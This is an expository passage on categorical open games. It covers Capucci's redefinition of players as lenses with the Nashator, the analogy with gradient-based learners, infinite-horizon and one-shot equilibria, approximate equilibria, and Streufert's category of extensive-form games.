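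Both theorems concern only Nash equilibria. In the July talk, Capucci and colleagues asked whether they could get subgame-perfect equilibria by replacing the Nash product with another way of combining selection functions, due to Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva.

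## Are there agents in the formalism, and what has later work changed?

Open games with agency divide strategies and rewards among players, and the theorems show that the resulting equilibria are correct. It is less clear whether the players are part of the game. They are not by a standard that Capucci had helped to set, and in 2022 Capucci revised the definition to include them.

### Agents as controllers

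The standard for what counts as an agent comes from the 2021 cybernetics paper, a companion to the one on game trees. It describes a cybernetic system as a dynamical system steered by one or more agents. An agent acts on the system by setting its parameters, and gets feedback through the outputs paired with them. When someone trains a neural network, the network is the system and the optimiser that adjusts its weights is the agent. In a game, the arena is the system and the players are the agents. The general theory is called categorical cybernetics. In *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022), the founders of the CyberCat Institute, which is devoted to research on the theory, describe its tools as models of bidirectional processes that resemble open games.

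Capucci and colleagues add in a footnote that agency is a property of the model, not of the system itself. A parametrised lens is just a lens in which the modeller has marked some inputs and outputs as belonging to agents. For example, their prisoner's dilemma with a single agent, who adds the two payoffs, can be modelled in two ways. The modeller can make the addition part of the game and have an ordinary maximiser play it, or leave the game unchanged and give the agent a selection function that maximises the sum. Both models have the same solution, but the boundary between agent and game is different.

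### The "no agents" objection

For neural networks, the agent is gradient descent, which is itself a lens. Its get function passes the current weights p to the network unchanged, and its put function takes p and the gradient g and returns the new weights p − αg, where α sets the step size. Attaching this lens to the network's parameters is an ordinary reparametrisation. A selection function is not a lens, so it cannot be attached to a game in this way. Capucci and colleagues drew the two argmaxes of the prisoner's dilemma as boxes on top of the arena, but said in a footnote that this part of the drawing was informal.

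A year later Capucci concluded that open games with agency "have no agents". Agents are supposed to be systems that plug into the arena, but here the players' preferences are only information attached to the arena's parameters. The selection function that picks out the equilibria works outside the game. Capucci calls this extra-diegetic, a term from the study of narrative for what happens outside the story, such as a voiceover. Capucci credits Bruno Gavranović, a co-author of the cybernetics paper, with insisting on the flaw.

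Capucci also complained that coplay does too little. Utilities, coutilities and rewards are distinct in theory but rarely differ in practice. In the translation of game trees, all three come from the same list of payoffs, which coplay copies, relabels or discards. Capucci and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2021 that the translated games use coplay in trivial ways. This makes it hard to explain why a game needs a backward pass.

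The complaints weaken the claim that games and learners are examples of the same kind of system, but they don't affect Theorems 2 and 3, because the equilibria are the same wherever one draws the selection functions.

### Sending back whole payoff functions

Capucci's repair begins by changing the information passed backwards through the game, replacing utilities and coutilities with entire payoff functions. A player considering a different strategy needs to know the payoffs of the alternatives, which a single payoff does not provide. Let V be the set of possible payoffs, such as lists with one number per player. Each stage of the game now receives a function u: Y → V, which gives the payoff for every possible move, not just the actual one.

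Coplay then follows from play, so the modeller no longer has to specify it separately. If play turns x into a move and u gives the payoff for that move, applying play and then u gives a payoff for x.

Since play depends on both a strategy ω and a state x, this produces a joint function of the two. An operation that Capucci calls the Nashator splits it into one function for each, holding the other at its current value. If the current values are ω̄ and x̄, the two functions are

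u_Ω(ω) = u(play(ω, x̄))

u_X(x) = u(play(ω̄, x)).

The player receives u_Ω and can use it to compare strategies. The previous stage receives u_X, which takes this player's current strategy into account. The backward pass supplies u_X here, whereas in the 2018 theory the composition rule had to compute a similar function separately to test the earlier of two games.

The context must also supply a function. The simplest context returns the game's payoff function whatever the players do. Capucci prefers one that returns regret, which is each outcome's payoff minus the actual outcome's payoff. Argmax picks the same strategies either way, because regret subtracts the same amount from every option.

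The last step makes each player a lens. Its get function passes the player's strategy to the arena. Its put function takes the current strategy and the payoff function returned by the arena, and gives the set of strategies the player finds acceptable. For an ordinary player, this set is the argmax of the payoff function. The players' lenses are composed in parallel, and the Nashator gives each player their own payoff function. A final operation then forms all combinations of the strategies the lenses return. Together these operations replace the Nash product.

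The table shows how this works in the earlier game where player 2 cannot see player 1's move. Each row starts from a different profile.

| Current profile | Player 1's payoffs from L and R | Player 2's payoffs from ℓ and r | Profiles returned | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (L, ℓ) | 1 and 5 | 4 and 0 | (R, ℓ) | no |
| (L, r) | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 | (L, ℓ), (R, ℓ) | no |
| (R, ℓ) | 1 and 5 | 2 and 2 | (R, ℓ), (R, r) | yes |
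| (R, r) | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | all four | yes |

Given a strategy profile, the game returns the combinations of best responses to it. Capucci proves that the profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is one of those combinations. The proof is short because a Nash equilibrium is a best response to itself.

The theorem covers only normal-form games, so it does not replace Theorems 2 and 3, and Capucci does not redo the translation of trees. The paper also uses one fixed set V for all games. Capucci admits that this defeats the point of compositionality, since games with different numbers of players need payoff lists of different lengths, and says a better version of the theory would avoid fixing V.

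### Why coalitions are easier to break than to form

The Nashator discards information, which helps explain the trouble with merging players. In the tree where player 1 moves twice, if player 2 plays L, player 1 gets 8 by choosing R both times. But if player 1's current moves are (L, L), the Nashator gives the opening decision a function with values 1 and 0 and the later decision a function with values 1 and 1, so the 8 doesn't appear in either function.

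The joint function determines the separate ones, but not vice versa. Capucci remarks that there is therefore always a canonical way to break up a coalition, meaning one that requires no further choices, but no canonical way to form one. The members also have to agree on how to share their payoffs, which the game does not specify.

The order of construction still matters for the same reason. If the modeller derives coplay for each stage separately and then joins the stages, a player who moves twice becomes two players. To avoid this, the modeller has to join the play functions first, derive coplay for the whole game, and then use the Nashator only to separate distinct players. The repair makes players part of the game, but the modeller still cannot build a game with long-range agency by joining finished pieces.

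### How far the comparison with learners goes

With players as lenses, games closely resemble learners that use gradients. Training a neural network also requires information about alternatives. The value of the loss, which measures the network's error, is not used in the update. What matters is how the loss would change if the output changed slightly, and backpropagation carries this information back to the weights. Capucci matches the parts as follows:

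| Game | Gradient-based learner |
|---|---|
| strategies | weights |
| payoff functions | derivatives of the loss |
| coplay derived from play | backpropagation |
| selection function | rule that turns a derivative into a direction of change |
| set of acceptable strategies | direction of change |

The main difference is in how feedback splits. The derivative of a loss with respect to two sets of weights has one part for each set, and adding the effects of the two parts gives the effect of a small change to both. Payoffs do not add in this way. In the tree above, player 1 gains nothing by changing either move alone, but gains 7 by changing both. Capucci traces much of what is distinctive about non-cooperative games to this loss of joint information. Some learners are more like players in this respect. Capucci points to competitive gradient descent, a 2019 method in which the learners behave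 as though they were competing. Florian Schaefer and Anima Anandkumar, who introduced the method, found it better suited to training generative adversarial networks.

Learners also take a definite step, whereas a player's lens returns a set that may contain several strategies. Running a game forwards like a training process would need a rule for picking the next strategy to try. Capucci sketches such a rule but leaves the general theory to later work. Iteration also needed more attention. In an undated post on adding it to optics, a generalisation of lenses, the CyberCat Institute wrote that almost all applications beyond game theory need iteration, and that its researchers had been handling it only semi-formally.

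### What became of the 2021 list

Capucci and colleagues ended the 2021 paper with four goals for future work: to extend the translation to infinite trees, cover other kinds of equilibrium, understand how selection functions interact with reparametrisation, and find a uniform way to assign selection functions such as argmax.

*Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2022), a chapter by the same four and Clemens Kupke, defines **infinite trees**, in which play may never end. A tree is still either a leaf or a node with subtrees below it, but it can now go on forever. One example is the dollar auction, in which two players take turns either to bid or to quit. Each bid costs $0.10, and quitting gives the other player a dollar. A machine with three states (A's turn, B's turn and the end) describes the game completely, and unrolling it gives the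 infinite tree. An endless play never reaches a leaf, so payoffs are assigned to whole plays instead of leaves.

The chapter doesn't translate these trees into open games, though Capucci and colleagues say they hope to extend the 2021 translation to them. The trees also have perfect information, so the chapter doesn't cover infinite games with hidden moves.

In the same chapter, Capucci and colleagues also define subgame-perfect and "one-shot" equilibria, again only for trees. In a one-shot equilibrium, no player can gain by changing a single move at any node, including nodes that play does not reach. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a one-shot equilibrium. Their main theorem is that the converse holds for games that are "continuous at infinity", where moves in the distant future have a negligible effect on payoffs. Repeated games qualify if players discount later rounds at a constant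 rate.

The condition matters, for example, in a game where one player may stop or continue at every turn, and gets 1 for continuing forever and 0 for stopping at any point. If the plan is to stop at every turn, changing one move gains nothing, because the player stops at the next turn anyway, but changing all the moves gains 1.

Continuity rules out such cases. If a player can gain by changing infinitely many moves, the changes far enough in the future affect the payoff too little to cancel the gain, so the player can undo them and still profit from the finitely many that remain. Among the profitable deviations, consider one with the fewest changes. Its deepest change must be profitable on its own in the subgame that starts at that node, since otherwise the player could have left it out. So the original plan was not a one-shot equilibrium.

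This result clarifies what went wrong in the 2018 theory of open games. Testing decisions one at a time is enough in a finite tree with perfect information, provided one tests them at every node, including those that play does not reach. The 2018 rule uses only the payoff of the actual play, so it accepted L at every node of the tree where player 1 moves twice.

Capucci and colleagues had also named evolutionarily stable strategies and sequential equilibria, which account for players' beliefs about where they are in an information set. The chapter covers neither.

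Later work has made partial progress on **selection functions and argmax**. The 2022 repair makes selection functions part of a reparametrisation and derives coplay from play in a uniform way, but the modeller still has to give each player an argmax after building the arena. Assigning argmax uniformly would turn any arena into a game automatically, so games could be composed as freely as arenas. In *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes*, an August 2023 conference talk, Capucci and Myers described cybernetic systems as "plants coupled to a controller" and gave a general rule that assigns to each set of parameters all the controllers that could attach to it. For games, these controllers are all the selection functions. The rule gives selection functions a place in the theory but does not single out argmax.

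### Chance, private information and approximation

The 2021 theorems leave out chance, which other work on open games had already addressed. Joe Bolt, Hedges and Zahn circulated *Bayesian open games* in 2019, and the University of Strathclyde's *Dr Jules Hedges* page lists it as a 2023 article in *Compositionality*. The paper covers games where players have private information, such as an auction where bidders do not know how much the object is worth to their rivals. The economist John Harsanyi modelled such games in the 1960s by giving each player a "type".

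Agency and chance are compatible, at least in principle. Capucci and colleagues note in the cybernetics paper that their way of turning an arena and a selection function into an older open game also works for Bayesian open games. Players who can randomise may make correlated choices, for instance by following the same coin toss. The Nash product excludes such choices because it represents players who decide without communicating. Capucci suggests that the 2022 version could improve the treatment of private information, because each player's put function also depends on their current strategy. A "strategy" could then include a player's preferences, such as an aversion to risk, as well as a plan. Neither paper extends the translation to trees with chance moves.

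Ghani turned to approximate equilibria in September 2025. A strategy profile is an approximate equilibrium for a payoff function k if it is an exact equilibrium for some payoff function that differs from k by at most ε. For example, the salesperson earns £9.50 from a 5% discount and £9 from a 10% discount. If ε is 25 pence, lowering the first figure and raising the second by that amount makes both £9.25, so the 10% discount becomes acceptable although it earns 50 pence less. This definition accepts only options within 2ε of the best, and when there are finitely many options it accepts all those within ε.

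Under this definition, if there are finitely many options, the approximate equilibria of two games played simultaneously are exactly the combinations of the approximate equilibria of each. Replacing one of the games with another that differs by at most ε then changes the whole by at most ε. For games played in sequence, Ghani proves only that an approximate equilibrium of the whole gives approximate equilibria of the parts. The converse would require a single change to the final payoffs that accounts for the changes in both parts, and Ghani thinks a proof is unlikely.

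Ghani uses the 2018 definition of an open game, in which a function lists the equilibria directly, rather than the definition with agency. Ghani says that the method should carry over to games built from parametrised lenses, but does not work this out. The method requires that coplay never enlarge differences between payoffs. The translated game trees would meet this condition, since their coplay functions pass payoffs back unchanged.

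### Games to compose and games to compare

Category theory, the mathematics behind this work, studies objects and the morphisms, or arrows, between them. In the theory of open games, the games are the morphisms. When one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two games can be joined into a larger one. Peter Streufert of Western University in Canada instead makes games the objects in *The Category Gm for Extensive-Form Games*, whose 2026 version abridges a longer work begun in 2021. The arrows in this category map the nodes of one game to the nodes of another, respecting the branches, information sets, moves, players and payoffs.

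Such a map may merge information sets but may not split them, so it preserves a lack of information. In the small game with L, R, ℓ and r, leaving every node where it is gives a map from the version in which player 2 sees the opening move to the version in which player 2 does not. The reverse is not allowed, because it would split player 2's information set. The two versions are therefore not isomorphic, meaning that they do not have the same structure in this category. Doubling every payoff does give an isomorphic game, since each player still ranks the outcomes in the same order.

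Streufert wants to compare the many formats in which economists write game trees. Economists assume that an important concept or theorem in one format should carry over to the others, but they have no general definition of a correct translation. Streufert has shown that isomorphisms between games preserve Nash equilibria, subgame-perfect equilibria and perfect information. The category includes games with both infinite trees and hidden information, and covers almost all the extensive-form games that economists study, with exceptions such as games in continuous time.

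Capucci and Myers observe that the original framework for categorical cybernetics also had no maps for comparing processes, although it explained how processes compose. Their 2023 construction adds such maps while keeping composition, and they report that it can express the Nash equilibria of games.

Open games are better for building a large model from reusable parts, changing who controls which decisions and then computing the equilibria. Streufert's category is suited to checking whether two finished games are really the same, or whether a result about one also applies to the other, but it does not assemble games. Streufert places open games among the related formats outside the category, and plans to connect the category first to another format, pentaform games.
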